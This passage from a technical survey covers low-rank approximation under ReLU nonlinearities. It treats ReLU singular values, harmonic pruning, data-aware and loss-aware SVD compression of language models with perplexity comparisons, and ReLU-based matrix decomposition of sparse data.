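Each L_k solves its own optimisation problem, and these problems are non-convex for two reasons. The first is the rank limit, since the average of two rank-one matrices can have rank two. This also makes minimising ‖A − L‖ under a rank limit non-convex, but there the SVD gives the answer for every k at once. The second is that the ReLU makes the error a non-convex function of L. With a single input x = 1 and A = 1, the error is |1 − max(0, L)|. It is 1 at L = −2 and 0 at L = 1, but at the midpoint, L = −0.5, it is still 1. No closed formula is known that would replace the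 SVD here, and there is no theorem that the solution for k + 1 contains the solution for k.

Sometimes we can choose solutions that are nested. For the identity on three dimensions, s_0, s_1 and s_2 are 1, 0.816 and 0.707. The best L_1 averages all three entries. One best L_2 averages the first two and keeps the third, and L_2 − L_1 is the projection onto (1, 1, −2), which has rank one. In the two-neuron layer, nesting depends on the choice of L_1. The matrices c·u_1v_1ᵀ that tie with A_1 as approximations to A are equally good choices, but A − L_1 has rank one only when c = 1.618.

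Even if the matrices were nested, with L_(k+1) = L_k + uvᵀ, they would not give a decomposition of the layer. ReLU is not additive, so the change in the layer's output from adding uvᵀ depends on L_k as well as on u and v.

### Estimating the values by gradient descent

For larger layers, Dittmer and colleagues compute an approximate upper bound in two steps:

1. Write L = WM, where W has k columns and M has k rows, so that the rank can't exceed k. Choose a finite set X of points on the unit sphere and minimise the sum of squared errors over X, using Adam, a standard form of gradient descent.
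2. Take the largest error of the resulting layer over X.

Computing ReLU singular values takes about as much computation as training a single layer. In tests on 4×4 matrices with random entries drawn from several distributions, the ReLU singular values were well below the ordinary singular values, especially at low ranks. The researchers concluded that a ReLU layer acts like a map with "smaller and fewer significant singular values".

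The first half of that conclusion is right, but the effect is limited. By the two-sided bound, the true s_k is always at least 71% of σ_(k+1), so a layer's spectrum can't be much steeper than its matrix's. If a computed value is below that level, X doesn't include the worst input.

Such misses become unavoidable in high dimension. If every unit vector is within δ of a point of X, the true worst error of L exceeds the one computed on X by at most δ(‖A‖ + ‖L‖). Reaching δ = 0.1 takes 32 points on the circle and more than 10⁹⁹ on the unit sphere in 100 dimensions.

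The first step also minimises a sum of squares rather than the quantity in the definition. This tends to produce an L that does well on most inputs but can do poorly on a few.

### The best weights for average error

Vodrahalli, Shivanna and colleagues (2022), in *Nonlinear Initialization Methods for Low-Rank Neural Networks*, replace the worst case with an average. They look for the L of rank at most k that minimises the expected squared error of max(0, Lx) when x has independent standard Gaussian entries. This average can be written down exactly. Let a be the weights of one neuron, let ℓ be the weights that replace them, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the two. The expected squared error of that neuron is

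½‖a‖² + ½‖ℓ‖² − ‖a‖‖ℓ‖κ(ρ), where κ(ρ) = [√(1 − ρ²) + (π − arccos ρ)ρ]/π.

For a given angle, the best length of ℓ is κ(ρ)‖a‖. Truncating the SVD projects each row of A onto the span of v_1, …, v_k, which gives it the length ρ‖a‖. Since κ(ρ) is larger than ρ whenever ρ < 1, truncation makes the weights too short. At ρ = 0.5, the best length is 0.609‖a‖. The best length is greater than the projected length because ReLU outputs are never negative, so the product of two outputs has a positive mean even when their weights are orthogonal.

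Lengthening individual rows doesn't raise the rank. The truncated SVD's error therefore exceeds that of the best L by at least half the sum of ‖a_i‖²(κ(ρ_i) − ρ_i)² over the neurons, a lower bound proved by Vodrahalli and colleagues. The gap is widest when k is small, because truncation then removes most of each row's length.

For A = diag(1.1, 1) and k = 1, truncation sets the second row to zero and has an expected squared error of 0.5. Keeping the direction (1, 0) but giving the second row the weights (0.318, 0) lowers the error to 0.449. Turning the common direction of both rows by about 13° towards (0, 1), and choosing the best length for each row, lowers it to 0.433. Turning helps because a small turn by an angle θ away from (1, 0) lowers the second neuron's error in proportion to θ and raises the first's only in proportion to θ², so a small enough turn always lowers the total. Vodrahalli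 and colleagues state a formula for the exact optimum that allows only the singular directions of A, and this example shows that it can miss the best matrix.

The example also shows how loose the two-step estimate above can be. All the functions are homogeneous, so averaging over the sphere gives the same L as averaging over Gaussian inputs. The L with the smallest average error sends a vector close to (0, 1) to zero, so its worst-case error is at least 0.97, although a worst-case error of 0.778 is possible.

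Vodrahalli and colleagues use their fitted matrices as starting weights for training low-rank image classifiers. This raised accuracy on the ImageNet photo collection by about 0.3 percentage points on average compared with starting from a truncated SVD. At 5% of full rank, one network's accuracy rose from 58.8% to 59.6%, but at 20%, the largest network's accuracy fell from 74.1% to 74.0%.

Before Dittmer and colleagues defined the worst-case error, researchers had worked with an average error over real data. *Efficient and Accurate Approximations of Nonlinear Convolutional Networks* (2014) takes a layer's responses y_i = Ax_i to sample inputs and looks for a matrix M of limited rank and a new bias b that minimise the sum of ‖max(0, y_i) − max(0, My_i + b)‖². MA then also has limited rank, so this is the same problem with a different error and an adjustable bias. To make it tractable, the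 method introduces an auxiliary vector z_i for each response and penalises both the distance between max(0, z_i) and max(0, y_i) and the distance between z_i and My_i + b. The ReLU now acts only on z_i, whose entries can be found one at a time by treating the positive and negative cases separately.

More than ten years later, *Theoretical Guarantees for Low-Rank Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still lists handling the ReLU directly, without a convex relaxation, as an open problem. Taking the ReLU into account does reduce the loss of accuracy in practice, but the error bound proved there for the nonlinear case doesn't reflect this benefit. (Fitting a fixed matrix of data as the ReLU of a low-rank matrix is a related but separate problem, since no inputs x appear in it.)

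### Layers with biases, on real data

Most layers in trained networks have a bias b, and max(0, Ax + b) is no longer homogeneous. Doubling x doesn't double the output, so the unit ball has no special claim to represent all inputs. Dittmer and colleagues considered removing the bias, or absorbing it into the matrix, but chose to change the set of inputs instead. For a finite set X of data they define

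s_(k,X) = min_(rank L ≤ k) max_(x in X) ‖max(0, Ax + b) − max(0, Lx + b)‖.

The bias stays the same in both layers. The training data is a natural choice for X because the layer only has to handle inputs like these, and using it avoids having to cover a high-dimensional sphere. The two-step estimate works as before.

In exchange, the values now depend on the data as well as the layer. By the same argument as above, s_(k,X) is at most σ_(k+1) times the length of the longest input in X. If the layer has no bias, doubling all inputs doubles the values. If the inputs in X span only k dimensions, projecting onto their span before applying A gives a matrix of rank at most k with no error on X, whatever A is. Adding points to X can raise the values but never lower them, so comparisons between two sets need sets of the same size.

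Dittmer and colleagues made one such comparison for two trained classifiers, each with three hidden ReLU layers. One had 20 neurons per layer and separated pulsars from other radio signals in the HTRU2 data set. The other had 100 neurons per layer and recognised handwritten digits from MNIST. Both classified 98% of test examples correctly. For each layer, the researchers estimated s_(k,X) once on inputs the network classified correctly and once on an equal number it got wrong.

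In both networks, the ReLU singular values grew from the first hidden layer to the third, and the largest values tended to be higher for correctly classified inputs than for misclassified ones. Both patterns also appeared in most of the other networks tested, which had between 10 and 784 neurons per layer and included networks trained on house prices and on pictures of clothing.

Dittmer and colleagues attribute the growth to the fact that inputs to the third layer have already passed through the first two. Since s_(k,X) isn't divided by the length of the input, longer vectors produce larger values. The same effect could account for part of the second pattern, if correctly classified inputs lead to longer vectors inside the network. They also found that the values fall quickly with k and took this as a sign that the layers are essentially of low rank, which led them to a pruning method. But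 if the data lies close to a low-dimensional subspace, the values would fall quickly for any weights.

### The Gaussian mean width

To follow up the difference between the two groups of inputs, Dittmer and colleagues turned to a measure of size that doesn't require a search for L. The Gaussian mean width of a set K is the expected value of

(largest gᵀx over K) − (smallest gᵀx over K),

where g is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. For one g, this is the extent of K in the direction of g, multiplied by the length of g. The square of the mean width acts as an effective dimension: to estimate an unknown point of K to a given accuracy, it is enough to take a number of random linear measurements proportional to that square.

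The mean width of a non-negatively homogeneous map is the mean width of the image of the unit ball. For a matrix with m outputs, it equals 2c_m times the average of ‖Σᵀu‖ over all unit vectors u, where Σ is the diagonal matrix of singular values and c_m is the average length of a standard Gaussian vector with m entries, roughly √m. The mean width therefore combines all the singular values into one number. For any non-negatively homogeneous map, it is at most 2c_m times the largest gain.

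In the plane, a set's mean width is the perimeter of its convex hull divided by √(2π). For the two-neuron layer, the matrix alone maps the disc to an ellipse with perimeter 7.38 and mean width 2.94. With the ReLU, the convex hull of the image is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1.414), which has perimeter 4.15 and mean width 1.65. The sector where both neurons are active is the only one where different inputs always have different outputs. It produces the curved part of the image, which lies inside the triangle and so doesn't affect the mean width.

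For a finite set of data, each sample of g requires only one inner product per data point. Dittmer and colleagues averaged over 100 samples and tracked the widths across the layers of the same classifiers during training. Misclassified inputs had clearly smaller widths inside the network than correctly classified ones, and the separation was sharper than for the ReLU singular values. The two groups had about the same width before the first layer, so the difference arose in the network. In most runs the widths were still changing when training stopped.

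They propose an explanation based on max(0, Ax) = D_xUΣVᵀx, where UΣVᵀ is the SVD of A and D_x is the diagonal matrix that marks the active neurons. For the output to be long, x must have a large component along a right singular vector with a large singular value, and D_x must not zero out the entries that this component produces. They suggest that misclassified inputs often fail one of these conditions. The mean width can't test this directly because it combines all directions into one number.

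## Cutting the rank of layers in trained networks

Truncating the SVD of a trained layer's weight matrix gives the smallest possible error in the weights for a given rank. But someone who wants a smaller network cares about errors in the layer's output on real inputs and, ultimately, in the network's answers. Those errors can be large enough to make the network useless even when the error in the weights is as small as the rank allows.

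### Harmonic pruning

Dittmer and colleagues call a layer of the form max(0, WMx + b) a double-layer, where W is m×k, M is k×n, and k is smaller than both m and n. Its weight matrix WM has rank at most k. A double-layer has fewer weights than an ordinary layer when k < mn/(m + n). For a square weight matrix, this means k is less than half the full rank.

Their pruning method, harmonic pruning, turns a trained network into double-layers of lower and lower rank:

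1. For each layer in turn, set the smallest nonzero singular value of its matrix to zero and measure the accuracy of the whole network. Pick the layer where accuracy suffers least.
2. Remove that singular value permanently. Split the truncated matrix UΣVᵀ into W = U√Σ and M = √ΣVᵀ, keeping only the columns of U and the rows of Vᵀ that belong to nonzero singular values. With W and M stored separately, later training can't raise the rank again.
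3. Retrain briefly if accuracy has fallen more than 0.5% below that of the original network, if a layer's rank is below 10, or if this is a tenth step. Then start again.

ReLU singular values inspired this method, but it uses only ordinary singular values. At each step, it uses the SVD to find the direction in each layer whose removal would change the weights least, then uses the network's accuracy to choose which layer to cut.

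Dittmer and colleagues tried the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using a network with three hidden layers of width 100. The network started at about 52% accuracy and fell permanently below 50% only after 268 steps, when the layers had ranks of 18, 8 and 6. At those ranks the network has 61,206 parameters, compared with 328,510 for an ordinary network of the same width. Nearly all of the reduction is in the first layer, which has 3,072 inputs and goes from 307,200 weights to 57,096.

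An ordinary network with layers of width 20, 9 and 7 and about as many parameters reached only about 40%. Low rank and small width are therefore not interchangeable. The third double-layer depends on its input through only six numbers, but its 100 neurons can divide that six-dimensional space along up to 100 hyperplanes, compared with at most seven for the narrow network's third layer, which has only seven neurons.

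Double-layers with ranks 18, 8 and 6 also reached roughly 50% when trained from scratch. So the ranks reached by pruning were sufficient for this task, but the singular vectors of the original weights weren't needed. Because the network was retrained so often during pruning, the experiment doesn't measure how well truncation alone preserves a network's function.

### Weighting the error by the data

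The squared Frobenius error ‖A − L‖² is the average of ‖(A − L)x‖² over inputs x whose entries are uncorrelated and have mean square 1, so plain truncation also minimises the average squared error in Ax for such inputs. Inputs to a layer in a trained network are usually much larger in some directions than in others, and errors in L along directions where the inputs are small have little effect on the output.

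To take this into account, collect sample inputs as the columns of a matrix X and minimise ‖(A − L)X‖ in the Frobenius norm over all L of rank at most k. Choose a square matrix S with SSᵀ = XXᵀ, for example by Cholesky factorisation, and assume for now that S is invertible. Writing tr for the sum of the diagonal entries,

‖(A − L)X‖² = tr((A − L)XXᵀ(A − L)ᵀ) = tr((A − L)SSᵀ(A − L)ᵀ) = ‖AS − LS‖².

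Since S is invertible, LS has the same rank as L and can be any matrix of rank at most k. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem the best choice is LS = (AS)_k, the truncated SVD of AS, so

L = (AS)_k S⁻¹.

The remaining squared error is the sum of the squared discarded singular values of AS. If XXᵀ isn't invertible, adding a small multiple of the identity makes it invertible.

If A = diag(1.1, 1) again and the inputs have XXᵀ = diag(1, 4), the second entry is typically twice as large as the first. Then S = diag(1, 2) and AS = diag(1.1, 2). The data-aware solution keeps the second coordinate, L = diag(0, 1), and has a squared error of 1.21, compared with 4 for plain truncation, which keeps the first coordinate.

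Most of the SVD's properties carry over. The truncations are optimal for this error, and they are nested because each increase in rank adds one term σ_i u_i v_iᵀS⁻¹, where σ_i, u_i and v_i now come from the SVD of AS. The input directions S⁻ᵀv_i are generally not orthogonal in the usual sense, but they are orthogonal in the inner product defined by XXᵀ. This means that for i ≠ j, the product of the coefficients v_iᵀS⁻¹x and v_jᵀS⁻¹x sums to zero over the data.

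The formula also extends to the case where earlier layers have already been compressed, so the layer receives altered inputs X′ but should still produce AX. Sinha and Fleuret (2026) prove in *AA-SVD* that the best L comes from two steps. The first uses least squares to find the matrix, of any rank, that best predicts AX from X′. The second applies the data-aware truncation to that matrix, with X′ as the data.

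### Measuring the error after the ReLU

The data-aware solution minimizes the error in Ax, the values before the ReLU, so it may not minimize the error in the layer's output. For example, let A be the 2×2 identity and let the data consist of two inputs, (2, 0) and (0, −3). The data-aware solution of rank one keeps the second coordinate, because 3 is larger than 2, but the ReLU then sets −3 to zero. The layer's true outputs are (2, 0) and (0, 0), while the compressed layer gives (0, 0) for both. Keeping the first coordinate would have given no error in the output.

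There are two separate reasons why the closed form fails here. Suppose first that replacing A with L never changed which neurons are active. With a_j and ℓ_j for the j-th rows of A and L, written as columns, the squared error after the ReLU would be the sum over neurons of

(a_j − ℓ_j)ᵀC_j(a_j − ℓ_j),

where C_j is the sum of xxᵀ over only those inputs that activate neuron j. Before the ReLU, every C_j equals XXᵀ, so one matrix S works for all rows. After it, each neuron has its own C_j, and no single S will do. This problem includes masked low-rank approximation, where only some entries of the matrix count, which Vodrahalli and colleagues describe as hard in general.

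The second reason is that L changes which neurons are active. On an input x where the original neuron j outputs zero, its error is max(0, ℓ_jᵀx)². This is zero when ℓ_jᵀx ≤ 0 and (ℓ_jᵀx)² otherwise, so the total error is no longer quadratic in L.

Gaussian inputs isolate this second effect. Since x and −x are equally likely, the average of xxᵀ over the inputs that activate a neuron is the same for every neuron. If each neuron stayed active on the same inputs, the best L would therefore be the truncation A_k. But as we saw above, A_k is not optimal because it makes the rows too short. For a layer with n inputs and m neurons whose weight vectors are random and of length one, truncation to rank k leaves a cosine of about √(k/n) between each neuron's old and new weights. Vodrahalli and colleagues also proved that if k is well above log m and √(k/n) is below 2/π, lengthening the rows of such a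 layer lowers the expected squared error by at least about ½(1/π − ½√(k/n))² per neuron.

Lengthening the rows reduces the error modestly. At a tenth of full rank, the exact formula gives an error per neuron of 0.394 for truncation and 0.379 after lengthening the rows, a reduction of 4%. The reduction is 0.5% at half of full rank and approaches 10% as k/n goes to zero. Vodrahalli and colleagues divide the total gap by n and find that the result grows with n if m grows faster than n. It grows because the total includes more neurons, while the guaranteed gap per neuron doesn't depend on m.

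The theorem applies to random starting weights, not trained ones. In a test on an image classifier with layers at a tenth of full rank, Vodrahalli and colleagues stopped fitting the starting weights at different points. The closer the low-rank layers' outputs were to those of the full-rank layers, the more accurate the network was after training. Fitting on real data instead of Gaussian inputs made little difference.

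### Plain, data-aware and function-aware truncation of language models

The clearest comparisons for trained weights come from language models. The usual score is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the actual next token (a word or part of a word). Lower perplexity is better, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over N tokens has a perplexity of N.

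Sinha and Fleuret compressed LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, using 256 text samples from WikiText2, a set of Wikipedia articles. They kept either 80% or 60% of the parameters in the compressed matrices. For a square matrix, that means keeping 40% or 30% of the singular values, because the truncated matrix is stored as two factors. After truncating, they could also refit each block, a group of matrices together with the attention, normalisation and nonlinear functions between them. Refitting uses gradient descent to bring the compressed block's output close to the original's. The table gives perplexity on other WikiText2 text.

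| Error minimised | 80% kept | 60% kept |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.68 | 5.68 |
| Weights | about 20,000 | about 500,000 |
| Layer output before the nonlinearity | 7.89 | 13.11 |
| The same, allowing for altered inputs | 7.68 | 12.19 |
| Weights, then block output | 7.35 | 10.93 |
| Layer output, then block output | 6.89 | 8.35 |

At 60%, plain truncation gives a perplexity far worse than that of guessing evenly among all tokens. Changing only the norm in which the SVD is optimal brings this down to 13.11. Fitting the block's output helps further. Even plain truncation, when followed by this refitting, beats the data-aware closed form at both sizes. We can't attribute all of this gain to the nonlinearity, because refitting also lets the matrices in a block compensate for each other's errors and adjusts biases and normalisation.

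The data-aware results also depend on which text the model is tested on. With 80% of the parameters kept, the best version raises perplexity by 21% on WikiText2, the source of the samples, but by 64% on C4, a collection of general web text.

In *Cross-Layer Subspace Coupling for LLM Compression*, Khilar (2026) used several methods to reduce one matrix in each of the 24 layers of Pythia 1.4B from rank 2,048 to 512. Across the configurations tested, the rank correlation with perplexity was +0.97 for the error in layer outputs and −0.43 for the error in weights. One method that chooses subspaces jointly across layers had a 37% lower weight error than a layer-by-layer baseline, but its perplexity was 159, compared with 50 for the baseline. Plain truncation gives the lowest possible weight error at a given rank, so the baseline must have been a different method, which makes the 37% hard to interpret.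 Layer-output error isn't a perfect guide either, since the method with the lowest such error had the second-lowest perplexity, at 60.

Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Sum SVD*, bring in the model's loss, the quantity that training minimises. They compute the SVD of AS for every matrix. Removing the i-th term changes A by −σ_iu_iv_iᵀS⁻¹, so if G is the gradient of the loss with respect to A, the loss changes to first order by

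−σ_i u_iᵀGS⁻ᵀv_i.

Some of these predicted changes are positive and others negative. The method removes terms one at a time, always the smallest remaining one in some matrix, and picks the matrix so that the running total of predicted changes stays near zero. As in harmonic pruning, singular values set the order within a matrix and the network's performance decides how many each matrix loses. The gradient takes the place of a trial removal. With 20% of the parameters removed, the perplexities on WikiText2 were:

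| Model | Original | Plain | Data-aware | Loss-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 66,275 | 16.04 | 11.40 |
| Vicuna-7B | 6.78 | 18,644 | 8.41 | 8.08 |
| LLaMA-30B | 4.10 | 946 | 6.61 | 4.83 |

Abbasi and colleagues also tested other selection rules on LLaMA-7B with 60% of the parameters kept. Their own rule gave a perplexity of 11.4, while removing the smallest singular values of AS across all matrices gave 32,750. Within one matrix, a larger singular value means a larger effect on the layer's output, but comparing values across matrices doesn't show which matter more to the network. Removing the terms with the most negative predicted change, which should have improved the loss, gave about 370,000. The predicted change is a first-order estimate, which holds for small changes but not for one as large as deleting a whole term.

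A closed form does return if we replace the loss with a suitable quadratic function. *Mind the Approximation* (2026) describes the construction. Near a trained network's weights, the expected increase in loss is approximately a quadratic function of A − L, whose coefficients form a very large curvature matrix. Suppose that this matrix splits into an input part Q and an output part P (a Kronecker product), both symmetric and invertible. The increase is then ½‖P^½(A − L)Q^½‖², and the same argument as before gives

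L = P^(−½)(P^½AQ^½)_k Q^(−½).

Data-aware truncation is the case where P is the identity and Q = XXᵀ. The split into P and Q requires every neuron to weight input directions in the same way, up to an overall factor. The separate matrices C_j of a ReLU layer prevent this. *Generalized Fisher-Weighted SVD* (2025), which compresses language models with this formula, examined how well a single pair P and Q fits the curvature of Llama-2-7B-chat. For some layers, one pair can leave a noticeable part of the curvature unexplained.

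## Low-rank matrices under a ReLU: decomposing sparse data

ReLU matrix decomposition compresses a single fixed matrix, rather than a layer that has to work for many inputs. Given a matrix X without negative entries, it looks for a matrix Θ of rank at most r such that X ≈ max(0, Θ). Lawrence Saul proposed the problem in 2022 for sparse data, meaning data with many zeros, such as word counts or images with a black background. The usual error is the Frobenius norm of X − max(0, Θ), which sums squared errors over fixed entries, whereas ReLU singular values measure the error at the worst input in the unit ball.

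Θ must equal X wherever X is positive, but it can be zero or any negative number where X is zero, so Θ can have a lower rank than X. For example, the 2×2 identity matrix has rank two, but it equals max(0, Θ) when Θ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and this Θ has rank one.

This is consistent with the earlier result that every rank-one approximation of the layer max(0, x) on the plane has a worst-case error of at least 0.707. We can write Θ = WH, where W has r columns and H has r rows. Column j of max(0, Θ) is then the output of a ReLU layer with weights W at the input h_j, the j-th column of H. In a decomposition we choose both the weights and the inputs, and only the outputs at those inputs have to match the data. If we use the Θ above as the weights of a layer, the outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1) are correct, but the output at (1, 1)/√2 is zero instead of a vector of length one.

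### An identity matrix from rank three

Rank three is enough for an identity matrix of any size. Place n ≥ 3 unit vectors u_1, …, u_n evenly around a circle and set

Θ_ij = (u_i·u_j − cos(2π/n)) / (1 − cos(2π/n)).

The inner product u_i·u_j is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 when i = j, so the diagonal entries of Θ are 1. For neighbours on the circle it is cos(2π/n), so their entries are 0. All other pairs are further apart and have a smaller cosine, so their entries are negative. Therefore max(0, Θ) is the n×n identity. The matrix of inner products has rank at most two because the vectors lie in a plane, and subtracting the same number from every entry adds at most one to the rank, so Θ has rank at most three.

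For n = 6, the first row of Θ is (1, 0, −2, −3, −2, 0), and each later row shifts this list one more place. The six singular values of the identity are all 1, so a truncated SVD of rank three drops half of them and leaves a relative Frobenius error of √(3/6) = 0.71. For n = 1,000, a rank-three SVD leaves an error of 0.998, while the ReLU decomposition is still exact.

As with the low-rank layers above, the rank before the ReLU doesn't bound the rank after it. But rank two isn't enough to produce the n × n identity when n is 5 or more. If Θ has rank two and ReLU(Θ) is the identity, then Θ_ij = w_i·h_j for vectors w_i and h_j in the plane, and w_i has a positive inner product with h_i only. So some open half-plane contains h_i and no other h_j, which means the two neighbours of h_i are at least 180° apart, measured through h_i. Together, these n angles cover the circle twice, so they add up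 to 720°. Therefore 180n ≤ 720, and n is at most 4.

We also learn little about X from the singular values of Θ. For n = 6, Θ has three nonzero singular values, all equal to 6. One of its rank-two truncations has the entries 2u_i·u_j, with first row (2, 1, −1, −2, −1, 1). The ReLU turns this row into (2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1), and the relative error is 1.73, while a matrix of zeros has an error of only 1. So the SVD of Θ doesn't split X into terms that we can drop in order of importance.

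This Θ has low rank but large entries. For n = 1,000, the most negative entry is about −101,000. *Subzero matrix completion for sparse data analysis* (Saul, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the sum of the singular values of Θ, its nuclear norm, grows like n³/π². Methods for filling in missing entries of a matrix often minimise the nuclear norm instead of the rank, because this makes the problem convex. Here, doing so can fail to reduce the rank at all. The nuclear norm is never smaller than the sum of the diagonal entries, which is n for every Θ that reproduces the identity. The identity itself attains this minimum, and it has full rank.

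### Which zeros help

The circle is a special case of a more general construction. Suppose that each row of X has a vector α_i in d dimensions, that each column has a vector β_j, and that

X_ij = max(0, α_i·β_j − τ‖α_i‖‖β_j‖)

for some threshold τ between −1 and 1. An entry is positive only if the cosine of the angle between the two vectors is above τ. The inner products form a matrix of rank at most d, and the subtracted part has rank at most one, so Θ has rank at most d + 1 even if X has full rank. Saul and colleagues also prove a converse, that any Θ of rank r comes from such vectors in r + 1 dimensions.

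Saul uses this in *A Geometrical Connection Between Sparse and Low-Rank Matrices* to find low-dimensional representations of data. The method computes the table X from high-dimensional vectors, then looks for lower-dimensional vectors that give the same table. The new vectors must keep the lengths and the small angles, but large angles only have to stay large.

Even when X has many zeros, Θ can't always have a much lower rank. A block of X that contains only positive entries appears unchanged in Θ, so the rank of Θ is at least the rank of that block. Saul and colleagues give an example in which X_ij is the logarithm of the greatest common divisor of i and j. For large n, over 60% of the entries are zero. But the rows and columns numbered 2p, for primes p up to n/2, form an all-positive block of full rank, and as n grows, the rank of this block approaches half the rank of X. Replacing the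 zeros with negative numbers therefore can't lower the rank by much more than half.

The same bound applies to data. For a table of connections between about 139,000 of a fruit fly's neurons, a truncated SVD of rank 1,000 has a relative error of 0.66. The largest all-positive block that Saul and colleagues found in this table has rank 59. An exact decomposition with a ReLU therefore needs a rank of at least 59, and possibly far more.

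### Filling in the zeros step by step

Minimising ‖X − max(0, Θ)‖ directly by gradient descent fails to correct entries where X is positive and Θ is negative. If X_ij = 1 and Θ_ij = −2, a small change in Θ_ij doesn't change the error, so the gradient doesn't push Θ_ij towards 1. Saul therefore introduced a second matrix Z, called a latent variable, and proposed minimising ‖Z − Θ‖ subject to max(0, Z) = X and rank Θ ≤ r. The constraint fixes Z_ij at 1, so the error falls as Θ_ij rises from −2 towards 1.

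Seraghiti, Awari and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerated Algorithms for Nonlinear Matrix Decomposition with the ReLU Function*, describe Saul's simplest algorithm for this problem:

1. Start with some Θ of rank r.
2. Build Z by copying the positive entries of X. Where X has a zero, use Θ_ij if it is negative and 0 otherwise.
3. Replace Θ with the truncated SVD of Z at rank r, and return to step 2.

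Step 2 finds the best Z for the current Θ. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, step 3 finds the best Θ for the current Z. The error ‖Z − Θ‖ therefore never rises.

Suppose X is the 2×2 identity, r = 1, and Z currently has rows (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1). Its singular values are 1.5 and 0.5, and its rank-one truncation has rows (0.75, −0.75) and (−0.75, 0.75). The next Z keeps the ones on the diagonal and has −0.75 elsewhere. The off-diagonal entries then become −0.875, −0.9375 and so on, and the error halves at each step as Z approaches the exact solution.

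Saul and colleagues prove that the error in the original problem, ‖X − max(0, Θ)‖, is at most the error in the new one, ‖Z − Θ‖. This holds because X = max(0, Z) and applying a ReLU to two numbers never increases the distance between them.

The truncated SVD in step 3 takes the most computation. Seraghiti and colleagues instead write Θ = WH and update W and H in turn by least squares, which reduces each round for an m×n matrix from about mnr² operations to mnr. *An Extrapolated and Provably Convergent Algorithm for Nonlinear Matrix Decomposition* (Gillis, Porcelli and Seraghiti, 2025) speeds this up further by overshooting. Before updating W and H, the algorithm replaces Z with WH + α(Z − WH), where α is at least 1. If the error doesn't fall, it discards the step and takes an ordinary one with α = 1. On random 1,000×1,000 matrices with an exact decomposition of rank 20, this took 0.9 seconds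 on average, compared with 7.9 without overshooting and 22 for Saul's algorithm.

### Compression compared with the truncated SVD

At any rank, the best decomposition with a ReLU is at least as good as the truncated SVD, because setting its negative entries to zero brings them closer to the corresponding entries of X, which are all non-negative. To measure the gain, Gillis and colleagues compressed several sparse matrices, choosing the rank so that W and H together contain about half as many numbers as X has nonzero entries. The table gives the relative Frobenius errors for three of these matrices. The errors for the overshooting algorithm are averages over ten random starts.

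| Data | Size | Rank | Truncated SVD | With a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 784×10,000 | 70 | 25.8% | 11.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 784×10,000 | 181 | 14.0% | 9.1% |
| lock1074, a structured sparse matrix | 1,074×1,074 | 12 | 67.3% | 0.1% |

The gain depends heavily on the structure of the matrix, and achieving it takes more computation. The algorithm ran for five minutes on each set of images.

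Each error reported with a ReLU is only the lowest that a particular algorithm found in the time allowed, and there is no known optimum to compare it with, as there is for the truncated SVD. On the MNIST digits, the six algorithms tested ended with errors between 11.5% and 12.9%. Awari, Gillis and Vandaele (2025), in *Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers for Nonlinear Matrix Decompositions*, go back to minimizing the original error, ‖X − max(0, Θ)‖. Their method measures the error on a matrix T that can have any rank, and gradually forces T to agree with WH. On 500 MNIST digits at rank 32, it reached an error of 17.7% in ten seconds and 16.4% in a minute, while gradient descent with Adam reached 18.3% and 18.0% in the same times.

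### Whether a best solution exists

The minimization problem with the latent variable Z sometimes has no optimal solution. Gillis and colleagues show this for r = 1 and the matrix X with rows (1, 0) and (ε, 1), where 0 < ε < 1/√2. Only the top-right entry of Z is free, and it can be any b ≤ 0. For a given b, the smallest possible error is the second singular value of Z. With ε = 0.5, its square is 0.353 at b = −10 and 0.260 at b = −100. It approaches ε² = 0.25 as b goes to minus infinity, but no finite b attains this value.

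For the same X, the original problem does have best solutions. Every matrix with rows (1, −v) and (−1/v, 1), for v > 0, becomes the identity after the ReLU and has a squared error of ε², the smallest possible. The two problems can therefore have different sets of solutions.

The original problem always has a best solution when r = 1. Then Θ_ij = w_ih_j for two lists of numbers, and the entry is positive only if w_i and h_j have the same sign. So max(0, Θ) consists of two non-negative blocks that share no rows or columns, each of rank at most one, and every such pair of blocks can occur. For a fixed grouping of the rows and columns, these matrices form a closed set, so one of them is closest to X. There are finitely many groupings, so the closest matrix across all of them is a best solution. Gillis and colleagues leave open whether a best solution exists for every X at higher ranks.

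### Convergence and hardness

Because entries can grow without bound, researchers are also limited in what they can prove about the algorithms. For the version that updates Z, W and H in turn, Gillis and colleagues prove that every accumulation point of the iterates is stationary, meaning that it satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum, though it may not be a best solution. For the overshooting version, they prove that some subsequence of the iterates converges to a stationary point, provided that the entries of WH at the zeros of X stay bounded.

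*A Momentum Accelerated Algorithm for ReLU-based Nonlinear Matrix Decomposition* (Wang, Cui and Han, 2024) adds a penalty on the size of W and H, which discourages unbounded growth in the factors, but leaves convergence to later work. *An Accelerated Alternating Partial Bregman Algorithm for ReLU-based Matrix Decomposition* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves convergence, under technical assumptions, for a different algorithm that allows a wider range of penalties. Awari and colleagues prove convergence for the method that works on the original error, but only when a smooth function, such as softplus, replaces the ReLU and the weight on keeping T close to WH is eventually fixed at a large enough value.

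Gillis, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Low-Rank Matrix Signing and Entrywise Power Matrix Factorization*, note that the complexity of nonlinear decompositions had not yet been explored, and study the case where absolute values or their powers replace the ReLU. They prove that finding the best approximation in the Frobenius norm is NP-hard even at rank two. The difficulty is choosing the signs of the entries of Θ, because 3 and −3 have the same absolute value. In an exact decomposition with a ReLU, X shows which entries of Θ are positive, so the proof doesn't carry over directly. At rank one, however, the ReLU problem looks harder. A truncated SVD gives the best solution with absolute values, but with a ReLU we have to find the best grouping of rows and columns, and the number of groupings doubles with every row or column added.

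## Singular values of smooth nonlinear operators in control theory

ReLU singular values and ReLU matrix decomposition both start from the error of an approximation. Control theorists instead generalised the definition of singular values as stationary gains, which are gains that stay the same to first order when the input's direction changes slightly. They worked with smooth maps and wanted to replace large models of machines and other systems that change over time with smaller ones.

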